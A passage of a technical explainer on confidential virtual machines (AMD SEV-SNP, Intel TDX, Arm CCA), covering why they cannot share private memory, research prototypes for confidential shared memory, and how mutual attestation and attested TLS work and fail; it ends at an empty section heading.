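# Sharing Protected Memory Between Confidential Virtual Machines

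## Confidential virtual machines and why they cannot normally share private memory

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine whose memory and registers the processor protects from the software that hosts it. Cloud customers use CVMs to process sensitive data on somebody else's computer, such as health records, bank transactions or the weights of a language model (the numbers that training produced). AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which a CVM is called a "realm". AMD processors with SEV-SNP began shipping in 2021, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer them, according to the overview *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*. Chips with Arm's technology were not yet widely available when Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) published *Sharing is caring*.

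All three designs block both the host and other CVMs from accessing a CVM's private memory. Most customers want both protections. However, the isolation between CVMs is a problem when two CVMs on the same computer need to work together, because neither can share a private page with the other, even after each has checked what software the other runs.

### What the host controls and what it cannot read

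A virtual machine is a computer made of software. It has its own operating system and runs beside other virtual machines on one physical computer. The hypervisor is the host software that creates virtual machines and gives them processor time and memory. In an ordinary cloud, it can also read and write everything inside them. Providers use background checks and access audits to guard against misuse, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that these controls don't change the architecture, so a rogue administrator or a compromised hypervisor still has access.

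When a program inside a virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor translates it twice. The guest's page tables turn the program's address into a guest physical address, which the guest treats as a real memory address. A second set of tables maps that to an actual physical page, usually 4 KB. On AMD's processors, the hypervisor writes the second set. On Intel's and Arm's, the hypervisor requests changes to the private mappings, and trusted firmware checks each one. Either way, the hypervisor chooses which physical pages a guest receives.

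A CVM's data are unencrypted inside the processor's caches. On AMD's and Intel's chips, the hardware encrypts the data on their way out to the memory chips and decrypts them on the way back, using a key that belongs to one CVM and that the hypervisor never holds. This slows programs only slightly. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports slowdowns of about 4% on a standard integer benchmark and 2% on server-side Java for third-generation AMD server chips. Arm's first version of CCA keeps realms apart through access checks in firmware, and a later extension adds separate keys.

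The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the processor, its security firmware and whatever the customer runs inside the CVM, since no processor can protect a secret from the program that handles it, as Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) note in *Intel TDX Demystified*. It excludes the hypervisor, the device drivers and all other virtual machines on the host, including confidential ones. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) assumes that these other virtual machines are malicious and may be conspiring with other untrusted components, and the design makes no exception for a virtual machine that the customer trusts.

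The hypervisor still controls when a CVM runs, can stop it at any time, and can observe the timing of its activity.

### Two kinds of page and no third

*CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2025) uses the term "disjoint memory model" for the rule that all current CVM designs follow. Each page is either private, so that exactly one CVM can use it, or host-visible, so that the hypervisor can use it too. A CVM needs some host-visible pages to move network packets and disk blocks in and out. On AMD processors, the guest chooses each page's type with one bit in its page tables. Vendors call host-visible pages "shared" memory, which is confusing here because they are shared with the hypervisor, which the customer distrusts.

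The rule against sharing private memory is older than CVMs. *Elasticlave* (Yu, Shinde and colleagues, 2020) found it in enclaves, which are protected regions inside a single program, and called it the spatial isolation model. Al Sadi and colleagues describe a binary memory model. Both models lack a page that two chosen machines can use and the host cannot.

The one-owner rule prevents a hypervisor from using a CVM of its own to attack a customer's. If a private page could have two owners at the hypervisor's request, the hypervisor could start a CVM loaded with spying software and map the customer's page into it. A check that only CVMs may access private pages would not stop this, because the intruder would be a genuine CVM. On an Arm machine without separate keys, it could read the customer's data unencrypted. On an AMD machine, it would decrypt the page to noise but could still overwrite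 it. The processor or its firmware can enforce the rule without determining whether a request is malicious, because it blocks every attempt to give a CVM a page that already belongs to another.

Strict page ownership also helps protect a guest from a hypervisor that remaps its memory. A guest might write a value at address A, which maps to physical page X. If the hypervisor then maps address A to page Y, the guest reads back something else. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the hypervisor only changes which encrypted page the guest sees. SEV-SNP therefore records one owner and one guest address for each physical page, and requires the guest to confirm every new assignment. AMD's stated aim is that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

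That aim is hard to reconcile with sharing. If two machines can both write to a page, each will sometimes read a value it did not write, which is the purpose of sharing. Read-only sharing causes less difficulty because the page does not change after it is first written. But any design for shared private pages has to replace the simple guarantee with a more complicated one that covers who may write where and who agreed to it.

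Attestation is a signed statement from the platform describing the software a machine started with and the hardware and firmware it runs on. It identifies the software by a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the machine's initial contents and configuration, which the verifier compares with the value it expects. If the attestation passes, a customer has reason to send secrets to the CVM over an encrypted connection. Two CVMs that verify each other still cannot share private memory, because today's processors give them no way to register that they have accepted each other.

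### An agent, a model and a gateway

Al Sadi and colleagues give the example of a user who talks to a language model through an agent, a program that passes the user's requests to the model, acts on the answers and calls outside tools. The agent and the model are proprietary and come from different companies. The user's prompts are private, and none of the parties trusts the cloud provider.

The agent, the model and the network gateway each run in a separate CVM on the same host. The agent sends prompts to the model and receives answers. When the agent needs something from the internet, it passes the request to the gateway, which checks the destination and makes the connection. The gateway is small and rarely changes, whereas the agent is large, changes often, and may write and run new code in response to the model's answers.

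A different company runs a fourth machine. It has licensed the same weights and offers its own inference service, running the model to answer its customers' requests. Under the disjoint memory model, the host's memory must hold the weights twice.

In this example, the prompts, answers and network requests are small and change all the time, while the weights can take up many gigabytes and stay the same from one request to the next.

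The parts could share memory freely if they all ran in one CVM, separated by containers or another kind of sandbox, but every company would then have to trust the shared operating system. The companies would also have to coordinate updates, because a change to the common machine changes what each of them must check before it hands over secrets. Some processors can also divide a CVM into privilege levels, but there are few of them (AMD allows four), and all of the companies must trust whatever runs at the top level. Separate CVMs let each company update its own part when it likes, but communication between them is slow.

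### Three routes from one machine to another

The agent can send its prompt through a hypervisor service, such as a virtual network or a virtual socket. This works on any host today. The hypervisor carries the message and can read every byte, so the two machines have to encrypt it, as they would on the open internet.

Host-visible memory is the more direct route. The hypervisor gives both CVMs access to one region of ordinary memory, which they use to exchange messages. The hypervisor can still read and write to the region, and it can give other machines access to it. Cheng and colleagues state that Intel's TDX provides no confidentiality or integrity protection for such memory. The agent's machine therefore encrypts the prompt before writing it. The model's machine copies the encrypted prompt into private memory before using it, because the host could otherwise change it while it is being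 used. It also has to check that the host has not replaced the new message with an old one. The model's machine returns the answer in the same way. Even with perfect encryption, the host can see when the two machines communicate and roughly how much data they exchange.

Confidential shared memory is a third kind of page, which the chosen CVMs can read unencrypted but the hypervisor and all other machines cannot. Apart from those CVMs, only the trusted firmware that sets up the page has any control over it, and the customer has to trust that firmware anyway. No processor on sale offers this between CVMs, but there are research prototypes on Arm's architecture, the first of which was CAEC.

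The obvious benefit of shared memory is speed. Yu and colleagues counted the operations their enclaves needed to pass a block of data one way without it. Each word required one encryption, one decryption and three copies, and twice that work if an intermediary enclave filtered the stream between two others. With a single shared region, the whole block required two instructions, whatever its size. The count somewhat overstates the work needed without shared memory, because one of the three copies is made in an extra enclave that keeps simultaneous reads and writes in order, and two machines that take turns could do without that enclave.

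Confidential shared memory was also faster in measurements on CVMs. Abdollahi and colleagues found that sending messages through it took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages through host-visible memory. Al Sadi and colleagues, who used different encryption settings, found that delivery was 2.5 to 14.5 times faster. Both teams used a cheap development board that imitates Arm's realms in software, and the gap between their figures shows how much the gain depends on the encryption used for comparison. I would not use either number to plan a data center. Confidential shared memory is almost certainly faster, though, because it avoids the cryptographic work that host-visible memory requires for every message.

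Sharing would also save memory, and for the two inference services this is the larger benefit. If both could read a single copy of the weights, the host would not have to hold a second. Abdollahi and colleagues tried this with two and three realms and small language models, and total memory use fell by 16.6% to 44.4%. Encrypted messages don't save this memory, because each machine still needs its own decrypted copy to compute with.

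There are also security arguments for and against confidential shared memory. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* lists host-visible pages among the places where a hostile host can attack a guest's kernel, using malformed input or well-formed input chosen to do harm. With confidential shared memory, the host can no longer attack through the shared pages, but the partner machine can. If the agent's machine can write to a page that the model's machine reads, the model's software must treat that page as untrusted. Whether this improves security depends on how trustworthy the partner is.

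### What "mutually trusting" can mean

People who ask for shared memory between "mutually trusting" CVMs may have quite different situations in mind.

In the easiest case, one owner has split a service into parts, as when the company behind the agent also runs the gateway. The company chose the software in both machines and knows both measurements, so it worries about bugs rather than malicious intent. It split the service so that an attacker who takes over the agent does not also get the gateway, and Yu and colleagues accordingly assume that an attacker may take over any of the cooperating parts while it runs. Even a single owner therefore wants a partner machine to reach only the agreed pages, with read-only access where reading is enough.

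Two owners may also accept each other's measured software. The two inference services can do this if each company has examined the program that the other uses to run the model. The companies themselves need not trust each other. The owners in Abdollahi and colleagues' system do not, and they share data only between machines that have passed attestation, in regions that both sides have agreed to. This trust covers only one build of the software, so an update requires a new check. Because both companies already hold the model's weights, sharing them reveals no secret, and each company only needs to know that the other cannot quietly alter the shared copy.

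The weakness of this arrangement is that a measurement establishes "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it, so a program with a back door can still have a valid measurement. Somebody has to know what the measured program does, and if the code is proprietary, the other owner often has no way to find out. An agent that writes new code after it starts is harder still to check, because the code that will handle the data does not exist at the time of measurement.

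That leaves owners who trust a partner to do its job but not to keep their data secret. Al Sadi and colleagues build their threat model on this case. In their example, the user expects the model to answer prompts properly but assumes it will leak them if it can, perhaps with the cloud provider's help. Confidential shared memory alone does not protect this user, because the model's machine is allowed to read the prompt and can then copy it to a host-visible page of its own, where the hypervisor can read it. The user also needs a limit on where else the model's machine can write.

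Trust can also be one-way, or cover only some regions of memory. For example, the agent's owner may let the model read the agent's prompts, but the model's owner would never let the agent read the weights. A useful sharing mechanism therefore needs a list of named machines for each region, with a separate permission for each machine.

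## How AMD, Intel and Arm processors tie each page to one virtual machine

In the example of the two inference services, both companies have a license for the same weights. The first company's machine, A, has loaded the weights into its private memory. The second company wants its machine, B, to read them there instead of loading its own copy. Both companies have agreed to this and the cloud provider is willing to help, so the hypervisor will do anything the processor allows. For simplicity, the example covers a single 4 KB page of the weights, stored in physical page X. A already has a guest physical address that maps to X, and B needs one too.

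The attempt fails on all three architectures, but at different points. On AMD's processors, the hypervisor can set up the mapping, but the hardware blocks B's read. On Intel's and Arm's, trusted firmware rejects the mapping before B can read anything. This difference matters for changing the restriction, because a vendor can update the firmware on machines it has already sold but can't alter their chips.

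### AMD's Reverse Map Table

On an AMD host, the hypervisor writes the second set of page tables, called nested page tables, and nothing prevents it from pointing one of B's addresses at page X. The protection lies in another structure, the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which works in the opposite direction: the processor looks up a physical page and finds the guest that owns it and the guest address where it belongs. In the programmer's manual for its processors, AMD (2021) lists these fields for each entry:

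| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Assigned | Whether the page belongs to the hypervisor (0) or to a guest or the secure processor (1) |
| ASID | The number of the guest that owns the page |
| Guest_Physical_Address | The one guest address at which the page may appear |
| Page_Size | 4 KB or 2 MB |
| Validated | Whether the guest has accepted the page |
| Immutable | Whether the entry is locked against changes by software |
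| VMSA | Whether the page holds a guest's saved registers |
| Permissions | Read, write and execute rights for each privilege level inside the guest |

The secure processor is a small, separate processor on the same chip that runs its own firmware. It generates the encryption keys, oversees the launch of each guest, and initializes the RMP. Once the RMP is initialized, software can change it only through a few special instructions.

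Each physical page has one 16-byte entry in AMD's table, with room for one ASID and one guest address. The table for 4 GB of memory is therefore just over 16 MB, and a host with 1 TB needs a table of about 4 GB. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* describes the table's purpose as a one-to-one mapping between physical pages and guest addresses. Sharing a page between two virtual machines would need a one-to-two mapping, but the entry has no field for the second machine.

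A page reaches a guest in two steps. The hypervisor first runs the RMPUPDATE instruction, which writes the guest's ASID and the guest address into the entry and clears the Validated flag. The guest then runs PVALIDATE, which sets the flag only if the entry contains that guest's ASID and the address the guest is accepting. Until then, any private access to the page raises an exception inside the guest.

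Asad and colleagues explain that RMPUPDATE has to clear the flag because the hypervisor could otherwise move a page to a different guest address after A had accepted it. A would then go on using the wrong memory without noticing. A's software must also never accept the same guest address twice. If A gets a validation exception at an address it accepted earlier, the hypervisor has changed the underlying page, and A should shut down or enter some other safe state.

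### B's read on an AMD host

B now reads the address that the hypervisor has mapped to page X. The processor walks B's page tables and then the nested tables to reach X, and checks the RMP entry for X before allowing the access. The entry must contain B's ASID and the guest address that led to the page. The page sizes must match, and the entry must be unlocked. B must also have validated the page, and its current privilege level must have permission to use it.

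B fails the ASID check because the entry contains A's ASID. It would also fail the address check unless it used the same guest address for the page as A does. The processor stops B and returns control to the hypervisor with a page fault.

The processor caches the result of this check with the translation, so it does not repeat the lookup on every access. According to AMD's white paper, the hardware clears cached translations when a change to an entry requires it. B therefore can't keep using a page after the hypervisor takes it away.

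A has no instruction for giving another guest access to its protected page. PVALIDATE accepts pages only for the guest that runs it. RMPADJUST lets a guest grant permissions on its own pages, but only to less privileged levels inside the same guest. The section on hardware sold today covers workarounds, but none of them adds a second owner to an entry.

The hypervisor could instead transfer the page by running RMPUPDATE on X with B's ASID and guest address. Once B accepts the page, it passes every check, but A's next read fails because the entry no longer contains A's ASID. If the hypervisor returns the page to A, the Validated flag is clear, so A gets the exception that its software should treat as a sign of attack.

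B could not read the weights even if the two machines took turns in a more orderly way. AMD lets a guest clear the flag itself when it gives up memory, so A could release the page and accept it again later. That would satisfy the RMP, but A's encryption key would not move to B with the page.

### The key as a second barrier

AMD's memory controller has one key slot for each ASID. Every memory access by a guest carries that guest's ASID through the caches to the memory controller, which uses it to select the key. A wrote page X, so the page is encrypted with A's key. When B reads it, the controller decrypts it with B's key and returns meaningless data.

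The secure processor generates a random key for every guest, so the keys differ even if the two companies start their machines from the same image. The keys are 128 bits long on AMD's Milan server chips and 256 bits long on the next generation, Genoa, and later. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. If the hypervisor copies A's encrypted page to another address, the copy won't decrypt properly, even for A.

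The RMP check and the key are separate mechanisms, and some accesses run into only the key. AMD's manual lists no RMP check for a guest's reads from addresses that it has marked as host-visible. If B marks its address this way and the hypervisor points that address at X, the read goes ahead and returns encrypted bytes. The hypervisor's own reads of guest memory go unchecked too, and the white paper gives the reason, which is that encryption already protects the contents. (On newer chips the memory controller can withhold the encrypted bytes as well.)

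For writes, the processor checks the page's owner regardless of the source, because an attacker can corrupt a page without the key. A table in Asad and colleagues' primer shows no check on a guest's host-visible accesses, but AMD's more specific manual requires the page to belong to the hypervisor when the guest is writing, so B could not damage A's weights this way.

The hypervisor also cannot get the data out by using a network card or disk controller to copy page X. The unit that translates addresses for devices also checks the RMP and blocks devices from accessing guests' private pages. Newer chips make an exception for devices that a guest has authenticated and accepted.

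These checks somewhat slow even software that doesn't use confidential computing, because the processor also checks writes by the hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines. AMD (2026) has specified a feature, RMPOPT, that lets the processor skip the checks on those writes in 1 GB regions known to contain no SEV-SNP guest's memory. RMPOPT doesn't change the checks on SEV-SNP guests themselves, so it doesn't help B.

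Both barriers depend on the ASID, which the hypervisor sets each time it runs a guest. If the hypervisor ran B under A's ASID, B would lose access to its own memory and saved registers before it could read the weights. B's pages would still have B's ASID in their RMP entries, and its memory and saved registers would still be encrypted with B's key.

ASIDs are also limited in number. The processor reports how many encrypted guests it supports at once, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* explains. Asad and colleagues say the limit is usually a few hundred. A host with more confidential machines than its processor supports has to deactivate one and flush the caches before it can activate another. Any redesign that gave each shared region its own key would have to use some of these ASIDs or add more.

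### Intel's metadata table and the TDX Module

On an Intel host, the hypervisor cannot write B's private mappings. A trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential virtual machine, has two sets of second-stage page tables, and one bit in the guest physical address determines which set the processor uses. The hypervisor directly manages the set for host-visible addresses. Only the TDX Module, Intel's trusted firmware, can edit the set for private addresses, called the Secure EPT. The Secure EPT's pages are in ordinary memory, but the hardware encrypts them with the trust domain's key and protects their integrity.

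The hypervisor therefore has to call a function of the TDX Module, giving it a physical page and the guest address where that page should appear. The function checks the Physical Address Metadata Table (PAMT), which holds a record for each physical page that trust domains may use. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list, *Documentation/x86*, compares these records to the ones Linux keeps for every page of memory. The hypervisor has to supply the memory for the table, but it can't read or alter the contents, because the hardware encrypts them with a key reserved for the TDX Module.

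A record includes the page's type, size and owner. The owner field contains the physical address of the root page of a trust domain's (TD's) control structures. Each record has only one owner field, and Intel (2025) states in its TDX Module specification that a page "can be assigned to at most one TD".

When the hypervisor calls the TDX Module to map page X into B, the module first checks that X is free. The PAMT tracks memory in units of 4 KB, 2 MB and 1 GB, and the page must be free at all three sizes. Otherwise the hypervisor could map a small page that lies inside a large page already assigned. X belongs to A, so the call fails and B's Secure EPT is unchanged. If B reads the address where X would have been mapped, there is no private page there.

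The function tests only whether the page is free, so it would reject a request to map X into A a second time, just as it rejects the request for B. A's agreement would not change the result. The May 2026 edition of Intel's specification still has the chapter on the PAMT (Intel, 2026).

Intel's processors also have a key for each trust domain. They select it with a number called the host key identifier, or HKID, which works much like AMD's ASID. For private memory, the HKID is set for the whole trust domain, rather than in each page-table entry as in Intel's older memory encryption. B therefore uses its own key for all its private accesses, whatever its page-table entries contain. Even if Intel changed the TDX Module to map page X into both machines, B would decrypt the page with the wrong key.

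The hypervisor controls the host-visible tables, so it can still point one of B's host-visible addresses at X, but B doesn't get the weights this way. B's read uses an HKID that belongs to the host's side. On some platforms, the memory controllers block accesses to private memory that use the host's identifiers. They check an Access Control Table, which has one bit for each 4 KB page to mark whether it is private. On platforms without that table, Intel warns that reading a page last encrypted with a trust domain's key may cause an integrity error or a mismatch in the bit that marks trust-domain memory.

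Transferring the page works even less well than on AMD. The TDX Module marks the page as free only after making sure that A can no longer reach it through its guest address, and it initializes the page before the page becomes private memory again. B would therefore get an empty page, and A would have lost part of its model. On platforms with the Access Control Table, the Module also overwrites a reclaimed page with a random value so that the host cannot see the encrypted form of data it might already know.

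### Arm's worlds and realms

Arm's hardware does not distinguish A from B. CCA divides a system into four worlds. The hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines run in the normal world, and realms run in the realm world. The secure world is usually for the device vendor's own services. The root world contains only the Monitor, the firmware that switches the processor between the other three.

The Granule Protection Table records which world each 4 KB page (which Arm calls a granule) belongs to. The hardware checks every memory access against the table and raises a fault if the access isn't allowed. Software in the normal world can use only normal pages. Software in the realm world can also use realm pages, and software in the secure world can also use secure pages. The Monitor can use all pages.

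Page X is a realm page and B runs in the realm world, so the Granule Protection Table would allow B to read X. Only the second-stage page tables prevent this. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the trusted firmware of the realm world, maintains those tables. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, the hypervisor first transfers a page to the realm world, after which the hypervisor can no longer access it, and then requests that the RMM map the page into a particular realm. The RMM checks that the page has moved to the realm world and that no other realm already has it mapped as private memory. X is in the realm world but is already mapped as another realm's private memory, so the RMM rejects the request and B has no address that maps to X.

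A realm also has an unprotected half of its address space for host-visible memory. That half can hold only pages from the normal world, and X stopped being one when the hypervisor handed it over. The hypervisor could map X there only after taking it back from A, and A would then no longer have X to share.

The result is the same as on Intel's processors, but it depends more on the RMM's check. The first version of CCA encrypts realm memory to protect it from someone who removes the memory chips, but it doesn't use a separate key for each realm. If a bug in the RMM let it map X into B, B would read the weights unencrypted, whereas the same kind of bug in Intel's TDX Module would leave B with the wrong key.

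*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts an inspection tool into the RMM so that a realm's owner can look for rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside the operating system's kernel. The hypervisor cannot do this because the Granule Protection Table blocks its access to the realm's memory. The tool reads the realm's memory and registers from outside the realm and sends the results to the owner in encrypted form. It found the rootkit Diamorphine, which had hidden processes and tampered with the system call table. Neither the realm nor the hardware needed changes. Whoever controls the RMM decides who can read a realm's pages, which makes Arm the natural place to try out confidential shared memory.

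Memory Encryption Contexts, the later extension, changes this by adding separate keys. A context is a number that accompanies a realm's memory accesses and selects their encryption, much as the ASID does on AMD. If A and B have different contexts and A's page is mapped into B, B reads noise, whether the mapping is mistaken or deliberate. To share page X on such a chip, the firmware would need to make both machines use the same context for it. Anyone who plans to share memory through a firmware change therefore needs to know whether the chip has the extension, and whether the version of the RMM specification in use allows two realms to use one context.

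### Which of these processors are on sale

AMD has included SEV-SNP in its server processors since the Milan generation, and Intel includes TDX in recent Xeon server processors. Abdollahi and colleagues say only that Arm's CCA is expected to be deployed.

Research on CCA still relies on substitutes for real hardware. In a paper from August 2026, Qu and colleagues tested their tool on Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform, a simulator that runs on an ordinary computer. This is only indirect evidence that CCA chips are hard to get, since a university group may not have access to a chip that a cloud company is already using. Still, neither of the two prototypes that share private memory between realms has run on a commercial processor with CCA. A customer who wants such sharing on Arm has to ask the provider for both a chip that supports CCA and modified firmware. AMD and Intel chips are easy to get,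 but they don't allow such sharing.

### What hardware, firmware and keys each enforce

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026; Das works at AMD) draws the main contrast between the two established designs: Intel puts the policy in one central piece of firmware, while AMD builds it into the hardware that handles memory accesses. The contrast holds for assigning pages but is less sharp elsewhere, because AMD's secure processor also runs firmware, which customers have to trust with their keys. Arm's design is closer to Intel's but does even less in hardware.

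| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Checks the page's owner and guest address when it translates a private address | Uses the Secure EPT for private addresses; on some platforms, also blocks the host's key identifiers from private pages | Keeps the normal and secure worlds out of realm pages, but does not separate realms |
| Firmware | Secure processor initializes the RMP and manages keys, but does not approve each new page | TDX Module maps a page only if the PAMT shows that it is free | RMM maps a page only if no other realm has it |
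| Key | One per guest, selected by the reader's ASID | One per trust domain, selected by its HKID | Separate keys for realms only with Memory Encryption Contexts |
| Where B's attempt fails | At the read | At the request for a mapping | At the request for a mapping |
| What B would read if the ownership check failed | Noise | Noise or an integrity error | The weights, or noise if the realms have separate contexts |

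## Proving to each virtual machine what the other one is

Suppose the firmware could map page X into B. Before agreeing to that, A's owner needs to know that B runs the inference program the owner examined, and A needs a name for B that the hypervisor can't redirect to another machine. B's owner needs the same assurances about A, because B will compute with whatever A has put in the page. Two machines that only exchange encrypted messages also need most of these checks.

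Attestation on current chips provides part of this proof. Vendors designed it for a remote customer checking one virtual machine, so it needs some additions before two virtual machines on the same host can check each other.

### From a fresh number to an encrypted channel

The verifier may be A, A's owner or a service that both companies use. It checks B like this:

1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before and sends it to B.
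2. B creates a new public and private key in its private memory, and hashes the public key together with the random number.
3. B requests a report from the platform and supplies the hash, which the platform copies into the report without interpreting it. The platform signs the report. On AMD's chips the secure processor does this, with a key derived from fuses that AMD sets during manufacturing.
4. The verifier checks the signature, and then the certificates that link the signing key to the chip vendor.
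5. The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects, and the firmware version with the oldest one it accepts.
6. The verifier recomputes the hash from its random number and the public key that B sent. If the result matches the one in the report, it encrypts its secrets to that key or uses the key to open a channel.

The two sides then swap roles.

The random number stops the host from replaying an old report. The new key matters because the host carries all the messages. Without step 6, the host could forward B's genuine report with its own public key, and the verifier would encrypt the secrets to the host. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) uses the same binding to deliver storage keys to CVMs on AMD's processors. Its whole attestation takes about 188 milliseconds, which is negligible for a machine that runs for hours but far too slow to repeat for every message.

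Step 5 covers more than the measurement. On AMD and Intel, a customer can start a CVM in a debugging mode that lets the host read its memory, and the report records whether this mode is on. AMD's current firmware also checks at boot for memory aliases (two addresses that reach the same memory), and Asad and colleagues note that the report includes whether that check was completed. Old firmware is a reason to refuse a machine even if its software is right. The procedure assumes that nobody can forge a report, but XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor can do so on SEV-SNP.

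### Attested TLS and its flaws

TLS secures most connections on the internet, so engineers tend to use it for the channel in step 6. Ordinary TLS checks that the other end holds the certificate for a network name. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this provides no assurance about the software and hardware there. Attestation identifies the software and hardware, but not the company that runs them. Attested TLS combines the two, but researchers have recently found that many designs combine them badly.

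In TLS 1.3, the client picks a secret number x for the connection and the server picks y. They send each other the public values g^x and g^y, called key shares. Each can then compute g^xy and derive the encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot. The server also signs the exchange with the private key for its certificate.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analyzed Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard. Both replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns that it has reached a machine with the right software but not whose machine it is. This allows a diversion attack, in which an attacker who has the attestation key of any machine in the world can redirect the connection to that machine, according to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026).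 For the two inference services, a key extracted from any one old server would be enough to impersonate B. Checking B's ordinary certificate as well makes this much harder, because the attacker also needs that certificate's private key.

In a relay attack, the attacker opens separate connections to the client and the genuine server, then passes the server's evidence to the client as its own. The attack works if the evidence contains only the client's random number, because nothing ties the evidence to either connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) distinguishes designs with this weakness from ones that also bind a key or certificate, which fail only if a private key leaks.

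Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in CVMs on AMD and Intel processors, uses a design of the second kind but still received a high-severity vulnerability listing in March 2026. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 bound the evidence to a temporary TLS key but not to the TLS channel, so an attacker who extracted the key could relay the evidence.

The listing followed from a formal analysis of attested TLS. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for seven ways to bind evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The analysis used ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven reliably tied the evidence to the keys that encrypt the application's data. One draft standard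 was withdrawn in July, and the company Privasys moved its software to attestation after the handshake in September. It is less clear whether Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for confidential containers, is still vulnerable. Sardar and colleagues list it as vulnerable in their September draft, but OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) implies that version 1.16.0 fixed at least one of the flaws. Anyone who relies on Contrast would need to check which binding the current version uses.

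The attack on key-bound designs is a good deal harder than the severity scores suggest, because the attacker must first obtain a CVM's private key. *TEE Anchor* argues that, under its assumptions, getting the key requires a physical attack. And an attacker who can read B's private memory could take the prompts directly. Sardar and colleagues rightly reply that keys can also be predictable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where some forms of a random-number instruction could return values that weren't random enough while signaling success. A machine restored from a snapshot might also generate the same key twice.

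A leaked key does more damage if the machine uses it for many connections. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can then run a false endpoint elsewhere for as long as clients accept the evidence for that key. Their system, TLSLatch, instead attests that the server generated the current connection's key share inside the protected machine. It holds back the client's data until the check succeeds, then lets the normal TLS connection continue.

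Sardar and colleagues prefer to attest after the handshake. Both ends derive a value from the connection's secrets and include it in the evidence. An attacker in the middle has a separate connection to each end, with different secrets, so evidence from one connection doesn't match the other. They argue that only a secret shared by both ends can prevent relaying, and a key share is public. But an attacker who forwards B's key share without knowing y can't derive the connection's keys, so TLSLatch should also stop the simple relay.

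In slides from March, Sardar (2026) lists no known attacks on post-handshake attestation, but this is weaker evidence than a proof of security. The formal models of the seven bindings also cover only a client that checks a server, and Sardar and colleagues make no claims about other configurations, such as two CVMs that check each other. TLSLatch supports mutual attestation between CVMs, and Gu and colleagues measured it on a server with Hygon's CVM technology, so it is the closer match for A and B. Whichever design they use, A and B should each check the other's certificate and evidence, and confirm that both belong to the same connection.

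### Why a measurement does not identify a machine

If the host starts ten machines from B's image with the same configuration, all ten have B's measurement. They run the same software but may contain different data. One may belong to another customer, and another may have loaded an old version of its stored files. Sommer and colleagues require the party that releases storage keys to verify which CVM instance is requesting them, because an attacker could otherwise load old saved data into the wrong instance.

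*Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in an earlier system, CoCoTPM, which gave each CVM a companion CVM that stored its security measurements. The hypervisor connected the two and could connect a customer's CVM to a malicious companion without the customer noticing.

A replacement between the check and the sharing is worse, because the new machine need not run B's software at all. Arm's design shows how this could happen. The RMM keeps a record called a Realm Descriptor for each realm and tells realms apart by the physical address of that record. The hypervisor supplies the address with each request and decides which memory the record uses. Suppose B's descriptor is at address D, and the firmware let A share a page with "the realm at D":

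1. A's owner attests B and finds the expected software.
2. The hypervisor shuts B down and frees the memory at D.
3. The hypervisor starts a spying realm and places its descriptor at D.
4. A asks the firmware to share the weights with the realm at D, and the spying realm receives them.

Each check in this sequence succeeds, but the address no longer refers to the machine that A's owner checked. Abdollahi and colleagues also argue against using the address because it would reveal the host's physical memory layout to realms and their owners. They considered two other existing CCA values, the Realm Personalization Value and the Virtual Machine ID, and found that neither both hides the host's layout and resists manipulation by the hypervisor.

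In CAEC, the RMM gives every new realm a fresh identifier and records it in a registry. It also includes the identifier in the realm's attestation token, Arm's name for the signed report. The signature covers both the identifier and the measurement, so A's owner learns which software the realm with that identifier started with. If the hypervisor replaces B, the new realm gets a different identifier, and A's request to share with B's old identifier fails. The hypervisor can still prevent A from sharing memory with B, but it can't redirect the sharing to another realm.

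The new key from step 2 also distinguishes B from its copies, provided that B generated it after launch and never shared the private half. This is enough for encrypted messages but not for a shared page, because the firmware that maps the page has to find B in its own records, which don't include TLS keys.

CAEC's identifier also makes relaying less useful. If an attacker passes B's genuine token to A's owner, the owner receives B's identifier, and the firmware will map the page only into B. However, a forged token could pair B's expected measurement with the spying realm's identifier.

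It seems A's owner should also confirm that both tokens come from the same computer, and repeat the attestation after that computer restarts. The RMM guarantees that identifiers are unique only within one system, so the owner could attest a genuine B on another computer and then pass its identifier to A. If identifiers are small numbers, a spying realm on A's own host might have the same one. Long random identifiers would make an accidental match very unlikely.

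### Who does the checking

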